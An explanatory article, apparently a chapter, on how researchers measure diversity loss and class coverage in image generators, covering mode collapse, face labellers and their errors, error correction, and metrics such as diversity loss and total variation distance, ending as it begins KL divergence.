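# Measuring diversity loss and class coverage in image generators

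## What does it mean for an image generator to lose diversity?

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. With Stable Diffusion or the image tools inside ChatGPT, for example, a user types a short description, called a prompt, and the program returns one or more pictures that fit it. When the pictures show people, some groups may appear less often than in the training collection, or not at all. Researchers call this a loss of diversity, and they measure it by counting or comparing many pictures from the same generator.

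### Drawing images at random

Almost all ways of filling a grid of pixels with colour look like static. A tiny fraction look like photographs, and some kinds of photograph are much more common than others. A probability distribution over images represents this by giving each possible image a weight. *Inclusive GAN* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes photorealistic generation as sampling, or drawing at random, from the unknown distribution of real-world images. During training, the generator learns an approximation of that distribution. To make a picture, the program draws a list of random numbers (the noise) and a neural network converts them into pixels, so new noise gives a new picture. A prompt such as "a portrait of a nurse" restricts sampling to the part of the learned distribution that fits those words. Many older face generators took no prompt and sampled from the whole learned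 distribution.

In this basic mode each draw is independent of the others, a point that *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of the field, includes in its definition of the simplest level of generation. If the first nine nurses came out as women, nothing in the program pushes the tenth towards a man. (Independence fails in the newer agentic systems that the survey also covers, where a controller inspects one output before ordering the next.)

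Diversity is a property of a set of images, not of a single image. If a generator returns a hundred portraits for the prompt "a person" and all of them show elderly men, the set lacks diversity, even though no single portrait can. Researchers therefore measure an image set, which is a finite group of generated images, often those made for one prompt. Many papers call this a batch. The set is only a sample of what the generator can produce, so ten portraits from a generator that produces men and women equally often can easily include seven men. Diversity also matters to ordinary users because, as Zameshina, Teytaud and Najman (2023) point out in *Diverse Diffusion*, a collection of similar images offers little that a single image does not.

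Two families of generator have dominated the field in turn. The first, generative adversarial networks (GANs), dates from 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns noise into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image is real rather than generated. Training alternates between making the discriminator more accurate and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator rates its images as more likely to be real. A trained GAN makes an image in one pass, and industry still uses GANs where speed matters, though *Visual Generation in the New Era* no longer counts them as the frontier.

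Diffusion models generate images by removing noise. During training, developers add noise to real images in varying amounts, and the network learns to predict and remove it. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over tens or hundreds of steps. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), a review, the version introduced in 2020 was more stable to train than GANs, and diffusion models soon overtook GANs on both quality and diversity. They are now the dominant design. Alternatives include autoregressive generators, which build an image piece by piece as a language model builds a sentence, and hybrids that plan an image this way and render it by diffusion.

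### Classes and embeddings

To tell whether a group has become rarer, we first have to sort the images into classes. A class is a single value of some attribute, such as one ethnicity label or one gender label. The class frequency is the share of generated images that fall in that class, so 12 images out of 100 is 12%. Because a generated face doesn't belong to a real person, labels for images of people record how the person looks to the human or program sorting the images.

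A sensitive attribute is a characteristic of the people shown for which unequal treatment matters socially. *Debiasing Methods for Fairer Neural Models in Vision and Language Research* (Parraga, More et al., 2022) argues that any attribute can qualify if society perceives it as a potential marker of underprivileged people, so choosing which attributes to list is not entirely a technical matter. Even a seemingly harmless attribute such as a postal code can stand in for ethnicity. *Fairness in Generative Modeling* (Zameshina, Teytaud et al., 2022) calls ethnicity and gender the obvious cases and adds body mass index, social origin and even camera quality. It also notes that sensitive attributes tend to come as a surprise, citing a soap dispenser that did not work on black skin because its designers had never imagined that it might fail there. Measuring diversity over a fixed list of classes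 can likewise miss failures on anything the list leaves out.

Researchers can compare images without naming any classes, but comparing them pixel by pixel works badly. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) explains that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can create a large numerical distance between the two versions, even though they look the same to a person. Researchers therefore pass each image through a neural network, usually one already trained to recognise objects, and take a list of numbers, called the image's embedding, from one of its inner layers. Similar images get similar embeddings, so they lie close together in the embedding space. What counts as similar depends on what the network learned, so a network trained to tell dogs from lorries may poorly measure how much two faces differ.

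"Coverage" means something different in each approach. Class coverage is the number or share of named classes that appear in an image set. For example, Zameshina and colleagues count the batches in which at least three of four ethnicity labels appear. Reference coverage, which Naeem and colleagues just call "coverage", is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby in an embedding space.

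### One hundred portraits

Suppose 70% of the portraits in the training data show people of class A, 20% show class B and 10% show class C. A generator trained on this data then produces 100 portraits. It can fail on class C in three ways.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Class C becomes rarer | 77 | 21 | 2 |
| Class C vanishes | 78 | 22 | 0 |
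| Class C stays, but its members look alike | 70 | 20 | 10 near-copies of one young man |

When class C shrinks or vanishes, the loss is between classes, and counting the images in each class reveals it. The ten near-copies are a loss within a class. Here the class counts match the training data exactly, so a score based on class frequencies can't detect the loss. Zameshina and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave variety within each class to later work. Their score, diversity loss, runs from 0 when every class has the frequency it should have, as with the ten near-copies, to 1 when a class has disappeared.

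A distance-based score, computed from how far apart the images lie in an embedding space, can instead fail to detect a missing class. It would detect the ten copies if they made up enough of the set. But if the people in classes A and B differ widely in age, dress and background, their portraits may be so spread out that the absence of class C barely changes the score.

A class that has shrunk, unlike one that has vanished, can also be recovered by drawing more images. At a frequency of 2%, a user who wants a portrait of someone from class C needs fifty draws on average, which is tedious but possible. A developer can also discard surplus images of classes A and B until the three classes are in the right proportions. Zameshina and colleagues use a procedure of this kind, which requires every class to have a nonzero probability because selection cannot restore a class that is missing from the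 learned distribution.

Scholars who study images as culture make a similar distinction. *Visualizing gamer identity through text-to-image AI* (2026), a comparison of Chinese and American systems, separates representational bias, which concerns who is included, from presentation bias, which concerns how groups look when they appear. These biases correspond only loosely to diversity loss between and within classes. For example, a generator could give members of class C a hundred different faces but dress them all in cleaners' uniforms.

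### Mode collapse

Much of this loss of diversity is called mode collapse. A mode is a peak in a distribution, here a cluster of similar images that together have substantial probability. Handwritten digits have at least ten modes, one for each numeral. Mode collapse occurs when a generator's output concentrates on some modes and includes too few images, or none, from the rest.

GANs are notorious for losing diversity because their training rewards the generator when an individual image passes for real, whichever mode the image falls in. Yu and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, since each generated sample can match any mode but nothing ensures that every mode is matched by a sample. In theory, training still ends with the generated distribution equal to the real one, but in practice it is unstable and often stops well short of that.

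Yu and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an artificial dataset with a known number of modes. Each image combines three handwritten digits as its red, green and blue layers, which gives 1,000 equally frequent combinations. They drew 240,000 images from each of several generators and used a classifier to identify the combinations. StyleGAN2, then one of the best GANs available, produced 940 of the 1,000, while an older design, SNGAN, produced only 571. A generator that made all combinations equally often would have produced each about 240 times, so chance cannot explain the missing ones. A version trained with an added rule that every real image must have a generated image near it produced 997.

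Real portraits don't divide into such clear modes, but social groups can be treated as modes. Minority groups appear in few of the training images, so they form small peaks or none, and Yu and colleagues argue that these modes are the most likely to collapse. Zameshina and colleagues use "mode collapse" to mean that classes already rare in the dataset become rarer in the model. In that sense, class C partially collapses when it falls from 10 portraits to 2 and completely collapses when it disappears.

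The ten near-copies are arguably also a collapse, on a finer scale, because older people and women of class C were modes too and no longer appear. Whether this counts as a loss within a class or between classes depends on how the observer defines the classes. If the observer sorts the portraits by ethnicity and gender together, into what are called joint classes, the women of class C form a separate class, which is now missing.

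Diffusion models are generally less prone to mode collapse than GANs, but *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) notes that on certain prompts they return almost the same picture whatever the starting noise. Memorisation of particular training images is one cause, but not the only one. *It's Never Too Late* (Harrington, Koepke and colleagues, 2026) found surprisingly little visual variation when sampling repeatedly from one fixed prompt with SDXL-Turbo and Flux.1 [schnell], two well-known models distilled to run in a few denoising steps. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) links such distillation to weaker effects of the starting noise, and distinguishes the resulting sameness within a prompt from the dropping of modes across a whole dataset. A model can have one fault without the other. For example, it might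 draw every kind of person across a thousand different prompts but the same kind of person every time for "a doctor".

Another cause is a setting that almost every text-to-image diffusion model uses. At each cleaning step the network makes two predictions of how to change the image, one that takes the prompt into account and one that ignores it. The program combines them as

γ × (prediction with prompt) + (1 − γ) × (prediction without prompt).

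With γ = 1, only the prompted prediction counts. In classifier-free guidance, developers usually set γ higher, which exaggerates whatever the prompt adds and makes pictures crisper but somewhat less varied. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts whose images split almost evenly between two modes at γ = 1, such as a subject facing left or right. They then raised γ while reusing the same 512 sets of starting noise. Their mathematical model correctly predicted which mode would gain share from the other, and that some variety would survive even at high settings. These prompts concerned poses and the colours of flowers. The model does not depend on what the modes depict, so a near-even split between men and women could plausibly shift in the same way, but the experiment did not test that.

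### Why it matters, and compared with what

The main argument for treating under-representation as a harm is that images influence the people who see them. *Online images amplify gender bias* reports an experiment in which participants looked up descriptions of occupations online, some using images and others using text. Those who used images saw more gendered material and afterwards reported stronger associations between occupations and gender. The average difference was small, 0.06 on the scale used, but for the occupation "model" the bias towards women nearly doubled, from 0.32 to 0.62. The images came from the internet, not from a generator.

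A second body of evidence concerns AI systems that pass a skew back to their users. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether arrays of faces looked more sad or more happy, and answered "sad" 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers labelled the arrays "sad" 65% of the time. When new participants worked alongside it, their own rate rose from 50% to 56%. The experiment tested judgements of emotion, not ethnicity, and participants were shown the algorithm's answers explicitly, unlike someone browsing generated portraits. Still, it makes it credible that a model can amplify a modest skew and pass it back to people. The volume of generated images adds some weight to this concern. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's own tools produce 4 billion images a week.

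To call something a loss is to compare it with a target frequency, the share that a class is supposed to have. Zameshina and colleagues take their target from the training data, while others use the population or an ideal such as equal shares. *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* reports a survey experiment on the public's views of this question, with a representative American sample. The choice of target can determine whether a generator counts as having lost diversity. For example, women make up around 20% of people in engineering professions, by the figure that Zameshina and colleagues cite in *Diverse Diffusion*. A generator that shows a woman in 20 of every 100 portraits of engineers has lost nothing compared with the profession, but compared with an even split it has lost 30 of the 50 women it should have shown.

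## How are images of people sorted into classes, and how accurate are the labels?

To count the women in 100 generated portraits of engineers, a person or program, called the labeller, must assign each image to a class. A generated face belongs to no real person, so the label records only perceived gender or ethnicity. Accuracy therefore means agreement with other viewers or with the group named in the prompt.

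### How labellers work

Many audits use FairFace, a neural network that sorts faces by race, gender and age. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) trained it on 108,501 photographs, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Three paid online workers judged each face, and the researchers kept a label if at least two workers agreed. If all three differed, the researchers tried three new workers and discarded the face if those disagreed too. They then trained a first model and rechecked by hand the faces on which it differed from the workers. FairFace is therefore trained to predict how most people would judge someone's appearance, and its training data excludes the faces people disagreed about most.

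A detector first finds the face in a generated portrait and crops the image around it. A classifier then gives each class a probability, and the most probable class becomes the label. Faces that the detector misses are not counted. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared several labellers while training a generator to show more groups. They found no face in 4.4% of the portraits from their starting model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and excluded those images. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, audited eight generators with prompts that named an emotion, and generated replacements for images without a detected face. They rejected the most images for "fearful", because several generators often drew people with both hands over their faces. If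 detection fails more often for one group than for others, the class frequencies are skewed before labelling begins.

A second method needs no labelled faces for training. CLIP is a pair of neural networks that turn images and texts into embeddings in a shared space, so that a picture lies close to a description that fits it. Onoda and colleagues wrote six or eight descriptions for each of five classes, such as "a photo of a Latino person", and averaged their embeddings into one point per class. They then measured how similar each portrait was to each point and converted the similarities into probabilities:

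probability of class d = exp(γ·s_d) / Σ exp(γ·s_k)

Here s_d is the portrait's similarity to class d, the sum runs over all five classes, and γ is CLIP's learned scale factor. The method works on images too rough for a detector to find a face. But the result depends on the wording of the class descriptions, which the researchers chose by testing different descriptions on 250 labelled photographs per class.

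A third method uses vision-language models, which take an image and a question and reply in text. Onoda and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, a separate yes-or-no question for each class ("Does the person in this image appear Latino?"). They compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next word and chose the class with the strongest "Yes". In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) instead told Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick exactly one of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a multiple-choice version that lists FairFace's seven races as lettered options and counts any reply that doesn't match an option as wrong. With separate questions, one face can score highly as both White and Latino, an ambiguity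 that a forced choice hides.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so auditors mostly use them to check a program's labels on a small sample. Raters also struggle with some of the faces that programs mislabel. When Wei and colleagues asked 19 people to label faces, they correctly labeled 89% to 97% of White, Black and Asian faces but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Much of the difficulty evidently comes from the categories rather than the software.

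With CLIP and FairFace, Onoda and colleagues scored joint classes, such as Black women, by multiplying the probability of the race by the probability of the gender. An error in either attribute puts the portrait in the wrong joint class, so joint labels are usually less reliable than single ones.

### Category lists and their gaps

Every labeller with fixed classes needs a list, and the lists differ.

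| Source | Classes for race or ethnicity | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Kärkkäinen and Joo | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | No class for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders |
| Onoda and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Indian, Latino | No class for Middle Eastern, Indigenous or multiracial people |
| Wei and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Others | "Others" combines Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces |
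| Mucher and colleagues | White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino, Other | "Other" includes Native Americans and Pacific Islanders |

Some groups are missing from the classes for practical reasons. Kärkkäinen and Joo started FairFace from the US census categories but dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few photographs of either group. An audit that uses FairFace therefore can't measure whether a generator shows them.

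People without a class of their own can be counted in another class. Onoda and colleagues have no Middle Eastern class in their list, but FairFace does, so they discard the probability that FairFace assigns to it and scale up the rest. Suppose FairFace rates a portrait 60% Middle Eastern, 25% White and 15% Latino. After rescaling, the probabilities are 62.5% White and 37.5% Latino, and the portrait adds to the count of White people.

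Merging classes has a different drawback, because it can hide the loss of a group. Wei and colleagues first planned separate classes for Indian and Latino faces, but dropped them because FairFace performed much worse on those two groups in a test on real portraits. The broader class, "Others", makes the labels more dependable, but its frequency would not change if a generator replaced every Indian face with a Latino one.

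These studies use two classes for gender. FairFace outputs only male or female, and Onoda and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes non-binary people. A third label wouldn't solve the problem, because appearance doesn't establish whether someone is non-binary. It doesn't establish whether someone is multiracial either, since viewers would place many multiracial people in a single group.

### Skin tone

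Some researchers avoid ethnic categories by classifying skin tone instead. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) used the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale as its classes for "ethnic bias". The scale is poorly suited to this because, as Mucher and colleagues point out, it was designed to describe how skin reacts to ultraviolet light, and it separates light tones more finely than dark ones. The newer Monk Skin Tone scale is meant for bias research, but they found its neighbouring values hard to tell apart when sampling colours from images.

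They therefore measured skin tone as a continuous quantity. A neural network first marks which pixels of the portrait are skin. The program then averages the colour of those pixels and converts it to CIELAB, a standard system with one number for lightness (L*, from 0 to 100), one for the green–red balance (a*) and one for the blue–yellow balance (b*). The angle arctan(b*/a*) gives the hue, and the ΔE2000 formula gives the visible difference between any two colours. These measurements can reveal differences within a class. For example, portraits that Gemini labelled Black had an average lightness of 31.5 from one generator and 50.1 from another.

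Shadows and lighting affect skin-tone measurements, as Mucher and colleagues concede. Kärkkäinen and Joo raised a more basic objection to using skin colour as a stand-in for race: it doesn't separate some groups, such as East Asian and White people. A generator that never drew an East Asian face could still produce a full range of skin tones. Skin-tone measurement is therefore a useful addition to ethnic classes, but it can't replace them for checking whether a particular group has vanished.

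### Clusters without fixed labels

Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *Stable Bias*, tried to measure diversity without assigning an ethnicity or gender to any face. They wrote 68 prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work", one for each combination of 17 ethnicity options and four gender options, both of which included "unspecified". Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 2 together generated 2,040 images from these prompts. A vision-language model turned each image into an embedding focused on the person's appearance, and a clustering algorithm used the embeddings to group similar images into 24 clusters.

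The researchers then described each cluster by the words in the prompts that produced its images. In one cluster, the most common gender words were "woman" and "non-binary", and the most common ethnicity words were "Black" and "African-American". Next, they generated portraits for 146 professions without naming any ethnicity or gender, and assigned each portrait to a cluster. Over 40% of the portraits fell into one cluster, whose images came mostly from prompts for White men or for people of unspecified gender. None of DALL·E 2's 210 portraits of laboratory technicians fell into the cluster associated with Black women.

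Clusters can show differences among people who would share a single label. When the researchers used 48 clusters instead of 24, prompts with the words "Latinx" and "woman" dominated two clusters, and the people in one had different skin tones and hair from the people in the other.

However, the clusters reflect how the generators draw a group when asked to. Luccioni and colleagues noticed many stereotypical Native American headdresses in their images, and a portrait of a Native American accountant in a suit might well land in a cluster associated with some other group. There is also no obvious frequency at which a cluster should appear. To compare the generators with American employment statistics, the researchers had to combine all the clusters in which "woman" was a leading word, and do the same for "Black". This reintroduces something close to labels, which is perhaps why all the 2026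 studies in the table above use fixed classes.

### Should anyone infer race or gender from a face?

Luccioni and colleagues chose clusters because they object to fixed labels on principle. They argue that race and gender are dimensions along which people place themselves, and that no one can determine them from a person's appearance. They also warn that when researchers adopt binary gender or a short list of ethnicities for convenience, the choice spreads through labelled datasets into later systems. Mucher and colleagues, for example, use a Hispanic class even though they note that the term refers to linguistic origin and that Hispanic people can have any appearance.

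Auditors reply that they are not identifying anyone. Wei and colleagues interpret their gender labels as the share of male-coded and female-coded faces that a prompt produces, and they describe their four racial classes as a measuring device, not a claim about natural human categories. Mucher and colleagues add that the constitutional objection to racial classification in the United States concerns sorting people to distribute benefits or burdens. Courts accept classification to investigate discrimination, for example when testers check whether landlords treat applicants differently, and New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

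This reply works well against the worry about individuals, since a wrong label for an imaginary face doesn't misgender anyone. It is weaker against the worry about the list of classes, because people without a class remain uncounted whatever the auditor's purpose. It also doesn't address the problem that labellers recognise typical members of a group most easily, so a generator could raise its measured diversity by drawing more stereotypical faces.

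### How often labellers are right

The simplest test of a labeller uses photographs of real people. Kärkkäinen and Joo ran FairFace on pictures from Twitter, news outlets and protests, none of which were in its training data. Its labels matched the human labels 95.7% of the time for gender and 81.5% of the time for race. Agreement on race was much higher for White faces (92.8%) than for Southeast Asian (37.6%) or Latino faces (24.7%).

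Generated portraits may be easier or harder to label than photographs, so Wei and colleagues tested FairFace on portraits from their eight generators. They used prompts that named a gender, race and age group, and checked whether FairFace recovered them. It was almost always right about gender and rarely confused Asian with White faces. Such tests are probably too easy, though, because a generator asked for "a young Asian female" tends to draw an unmistakable example. Audits have to label portraits from prompts that name no group, and many more of those faces are ambiguous.

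Other checks are much smaller. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), an audit of gender stereotypes, labelled 8,100 images with the program DeepFace. One of its authors reviewed 50 of them and agreed with the program on 48. With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The authors acknowledge this weakness but argue that only implausibly large errors, all in one direction, could explain their finding of 76.4% men. That argument is reasonable for so large an imbalance, but it wouldn't support a claim about a difference of two or three percentage points.

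When no correct answer exists, researchers can still measure how far labellers agree with one another. Raw agreement is misleading if one class dominates, because two labellers who called almost everyone White would agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two labellers each call 80 of 100 portraits White and agree on 84 portraits. If they assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would agree on 68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68), so κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By a common rule of thumb, values above about 0.6 count as substantial agreement.

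Onoda and colleagues compared CLIP, FairFace and Qwen2.5-VL as labellers of portraits that their base model generated from prompts naming an occupation but no group. For race, κ between pairs of labellers was only 0.37 to 0.45. Disagreement was concentrated in the portraits that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino. All three labels matched for just 14% to 26% of these, compared with 53% to 80% of those FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian.

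Onoda and colleagues tested CLIP on 2,500 real photographs, 500 from each class. Its average accuracy across the classes was 76.7%, not far below FairFace's 80.5%, but it labelled 212 of the 500 White faces as Latino. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions from CLIP's White or Latino class alone.

Mucher and colleagues found a similar problem with Gemini. Two members of the team and Gemini labelled 300 generated portraits. Agreement (κ) was 0.786 between the two humans and averaged 0.715 between a human and Gemini. For the Hispanic class, agreement among all three was only 0.463 (Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters). In 59% of the disagreements over that class, the competing label was White. Gemini tended to label faces Hispanic when the humans labelled them White, an error in the same direction as CLIP's. But the humans also disagreed with each other about who looked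 Hispanic.

These disagreements affect the measured class frequencies. In the experiment by Onoda and colleagues, FairFace labelled 23.8% of the base model's portraits as Latino, but CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL both confirmed at most about a quarter of those labels. The same model's balance score, which reaches 1 when all five classes are equally common, was 0.286 with Qwen2.5-VL as labeller, 0.423 with CLIP and 0.494 with FairFace. Scores from two audits are therefore comparable only if both used the same labeller.

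Gender labels are much more consistent. On portraits from another generator, FLUX.1-dev, CLIP and FairFace agreed about gender on roughly 98% of images. But the classifiers can still disagree. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the balance scores based on CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL labels imply an almost exactly even split between men and women, while the score based on FairFace labels implies a split of about 59 to 41.

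### How wrong labels distort class frequencies

If a labeller's mistakes cancelled out, frequencies could be right even though many individual labels were wrong. Usually they don't cancel. Two rates determine the outcome. Sensitivity (s) is the share of a class's members that receive the class's label. The false-positive rate (f) is the share of everyone else that receives it by mistake. If the class's true share is p, then on average

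measured share = s·p + f·(1 − p).

If a class makes up 10% of the images, a labeller with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate measures its share as 13.5%. Images correctly assigned to the class contribute 9 percentage points (90% of 10%), and images wrongly assigned to it contribute another 4.5 (5% of 90%). If the class is absent, the measured share is still 5%.

With these rates, any class below a third of the images looks more common than it is and any class above a third looks rarer, so the generator appears more balanced than it is. If a class falls from 10% to 2% of the images, it loses four-fifths of its share, but its measured share falls only by about half, from 13.5% to 6.7%. Applying the same labeller to the training data doesn't remove the problem, because if the error rates are the same in both sets of images, the measured difference in a class's share is the true difference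 multiplied by s − f, here 0.85.

That condition can easily fail, because the false-positive rate depends on who else is in the images. CLIP labeled 42% of White faces as Latino. In a set of portraits that is 60% White, this error alone would add about 25 percentage points to the Latino share, but it would add nothing in a set without White people.

An auditor who knows both rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true share:

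true share = (measured share − f) / (s − f)

For the example above, (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) gives 10%, and a measured share of 5% is corrected to zero. The estimate's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the rates, and for a rare class it depends almost entirely on f. If the auditor assumes f is 5% but it is really 7%, an absent class appears to have a share of 2.4%. If f is really 3%, the estimate is −2.4%, which is impossible. An auditor this uncertain about f can't distinguish a class that has vanished from one that has become rare.

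### Correcting the measurement

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, turned this idea into a procedure called CLEAM and tested it on generated images. To get labels close to the truth, they first paid online workers to label about 9,000 images from each of two GANs, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, for gender and for black hair. They got gender labels for about 2,000 Stable Diffusion images in a similar way.

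CLEAM works with two classes. The auditor draws 30 batches of 400 images, labels them with a program, and calculates the average measured share of one class. The rearranged formula then converts this average into a corrected share. To get a 95% confidence interval, the auditor takes the measured average plus or minus 1.96 times the standard deviation of the batch results divided by √30, and puts both ends through the same formula. The interval reflects only random variation between samples and assumes that the labeller's accuracy is known exactly.

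Without the CLEAM correction, even an accurate classifier produced noticeable errors. Human labellers classed 64.2% of StyleGAN2's faces as women. A classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% put the share at 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%. CLEAM raised that estimate to 63.8%, reducing the error to 0.62%. With a weaker, 86% accurate classifier, CLEAM reduced the error from 17.13% to 0.93%.

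The results for Stable Diffusion show that even a low false-positive rate can distort the measured share of women. CLIP correctly labelled 99.8% of women and 97.5% of men. But more than four-fifths of the faces generated for the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual" were men, so mislabelling 2.5% of them as women raised the measured share of women to 20.3%, compared with 18.6% by the human labels. The corrected figure was 18.7%.

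Teo and colleagues concluded that several gains reported in earlier research were smaller than the 4.98% error that the classifier could introduce by itself. One well-known method for making GANs fairer had reported a relative improvement of 2.35% using the same type of classifier, and two later methods had reported further gains of 0.32% and 0.75%. These gains are too small to show whether the methods worked.

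CLEAM also did better than Black Box Shift Estimation, an existing general-purpose correction, which left errors of roughly 3.4% to 4.2%. However, CLEAM needs the right accuracy rates for the classifier. Teo and colleagues measured theirs on real photographs and found them a good approximation for their generated images. Applying rates from one set of images to another is less safe for race. FairFace recognised 51.0% of Southeast Asian faces in protest photographs but only 15.2% in news photographs, so an auditor who used one collection's rate to correct results from the other could be wrong by a factor of three.

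Race also requires more than two classes. To extend the correction, the auditor makes a table of how often members of each class receive each label, writes one equation per label, and solves the equations together for the true shares. If a labeller treats two groups almost alike, their entries in the table are nearly the same, and a small error in the table produces a large error in the estimated shares. The correction is therefore least stable for classes such as Latino and Indian, where it would be most useful.

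The 2026 studies deal with labelling errors in other ways. Wei and colleagues merge the classes that FairFace confuses and test the classifier on images from the generators they audit. Mucher and colleagues leave their frequencies uncorrected and warn readers about the Hispanic figures. Onoda and colleagues report every result under three labellers and also recalculate the balance score using only the portraits on which all three agree. Their training still improved the score on those portraits, which is good evidence that the training helped. This subset gives poor estimates of group frequencies, however, because it excludes most of the portraits that FairFace labels Indian or Latino and so makes both groups look rarer.

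Formulas of this kind can estimate that a generator shows women in 18.7% of its portraits, but they can't identify which portraits in a particular set of ten are mislabeled.

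## How is the gap between actual and target frequencies scored?

Once every image has a label, an auditor can compare how often the generator produced each class with how often it should have. Several formulas reduce the gap to a single number, and different formulas can rank the same two generators in opposite orders. The example below uses four classes and two generators, X and Y, with the target already given, since choosing a target is a separate problem.

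| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 70% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Generator X | 75% | 15% | 9% | 1% |
| Generator Y | 60% | 20% | 14% | 6% |

X stays within five percentage points of the target for every class, but it shows class 4 only a fifth as often as it should. Y shows class 1 ten percentage points less often than it should and all the smaller classes slightly too often.

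### Diversity loss

Zameshina and colleagues define diversity loss as

Δ = 1 − min(p_i / t_i)

Here p_i is the actual frequency of class i and t_i is its target frequency. The minimum runs over all classes with a target above zero. For X, the four ratios are 1.07, 1, 0.9 and 0.2, so Δ is 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. For Y, the smallest ratio is 60/70, or about 0.86, so Δ is 0.14.

Δ is therefore the largest relative shortfall of any class. X produces 80% fewer class 4 images than it should. Δ depends only on the worst-served class because extra portraits of class 1 don't help someone who wants a portrait of a person from class 4, and an average over classes would let good results for large groups hide the loss of a small one. If a class vanishes, its ratio is 0 and Δ is 1, whether the class should have had 50% of the images or 0.5%. Δ can't be negative, because both lists add up to 100%, so at least one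 class must be at or below its target.

Δ is also the average share of images a developer must discard to correct the frequencies. The selection procedure described earlier keeps every image of the worst-served class and discards some of the others at random. From 1,000 images generated by X, it would keep on average all 10 in class 4, 20 of the 90 in class 3, 30 of the 150 in class 2 and 140 of the 750 in class 1. These 200 images are in exactly the target proportions. Since X keeps only 1 − Δ = 20% of its images, a developer must generate about five for each usable one. The procedure would keep about 857 of 1,000 images from Y, and none from a generator with Δ = 1.

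Because Δ depends only on the worst class, it can miss changes in the others. If class 4 is missing, Δ is 1 whether or not classes 2 and 3 are missing too, and improving every class except the worst leaves the score unchanged. Over-representation also has little effect on Δ. If class 4 tripled to 15% and the other classes shrank in proportion, Δ would be only 0.11. And because a tiny class counts as much as a large one, Δ is very sensitive to chance when a class should supply only a few images, a problem discussed in a later section.

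Labelling errors can also hide the loss of a class. With the labeller from the earlier example, a vanished class still appears to make up 5% of the images. If its target is 10%, the measured Δ is 0.5 instead of 1.

The formula predates image generators. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, list it as "separation distance", which probability theorists use to study how quickly a random process settles into its long-run behaviour. They note that it isn't a true metric. One reason is that swapping the two lists can change the result, so an auditor must keep track of which list is the target.

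### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p_i − t_i|

For X, the differences are 5, 0, 1 and 4 percentage points, which add up to 10, so the distance is 0.05. For Y, they are 10, 5, 4 and 1, and the distance is 0.10. By this measure X is twice as close to the target, but by Δ it is far worse.

Because of the halving, the number is the share of images that would have to change class for the frequencies to match the target. In 1,000 images, X has 50 too many of class 1, so 10 of those would have to become class 3 and 40 would have to become class 4. Y would need 100 changes. Gibbs and Su define the number equivalently as the largest gap between actual and target probability for any group of classes. In X, for example, classes 3 and 4 should together make up 15% of the images but make up 10%, and no other group has a larger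 gap.

Δ is the largest relative shortfall in any class, and total variation distance is the average relative shortfall weighted by target frequency, where a class at or above its target counts as zero. X's 80% shortfall in class 4 has a weight of only 0.05, so it adds 0.04 to the distance. Y's 14% shortfall in class 1 has a weight of 0.70, so it adds 0.10.

Total variation distance is never greater than Δ, since an average can't exceed the largest value. But it can be much smaller. If 20 classes should each have 5% of the images, and a generator produces 19 of them equally often but never produces the last one, Δ is 1 and total variation distance is 0.05. X also has a total variation distance of 0.05, but it doesn't lose any class entirely.

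Total variation distance also does not depend on how a surplus or shortfall is spread across classes. Gibbs and Su compare two distributions over ten classes that should each have 10%. Five classes have none in both distributions. In the first, one of the remaining classes has 60% and the other four have 10% each, while in the second all five have 20% each. The distance is 0.5 in both cases.

### Kullback-Leibler divergence

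Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares frequencies by the logarithm of their ratio. It has two directions, which give different results:

KL(actual‖target) = Σ p_i ln(p_i / t_i)

KL(target‖actual) = Σ t_i ln(t_i / p_i)

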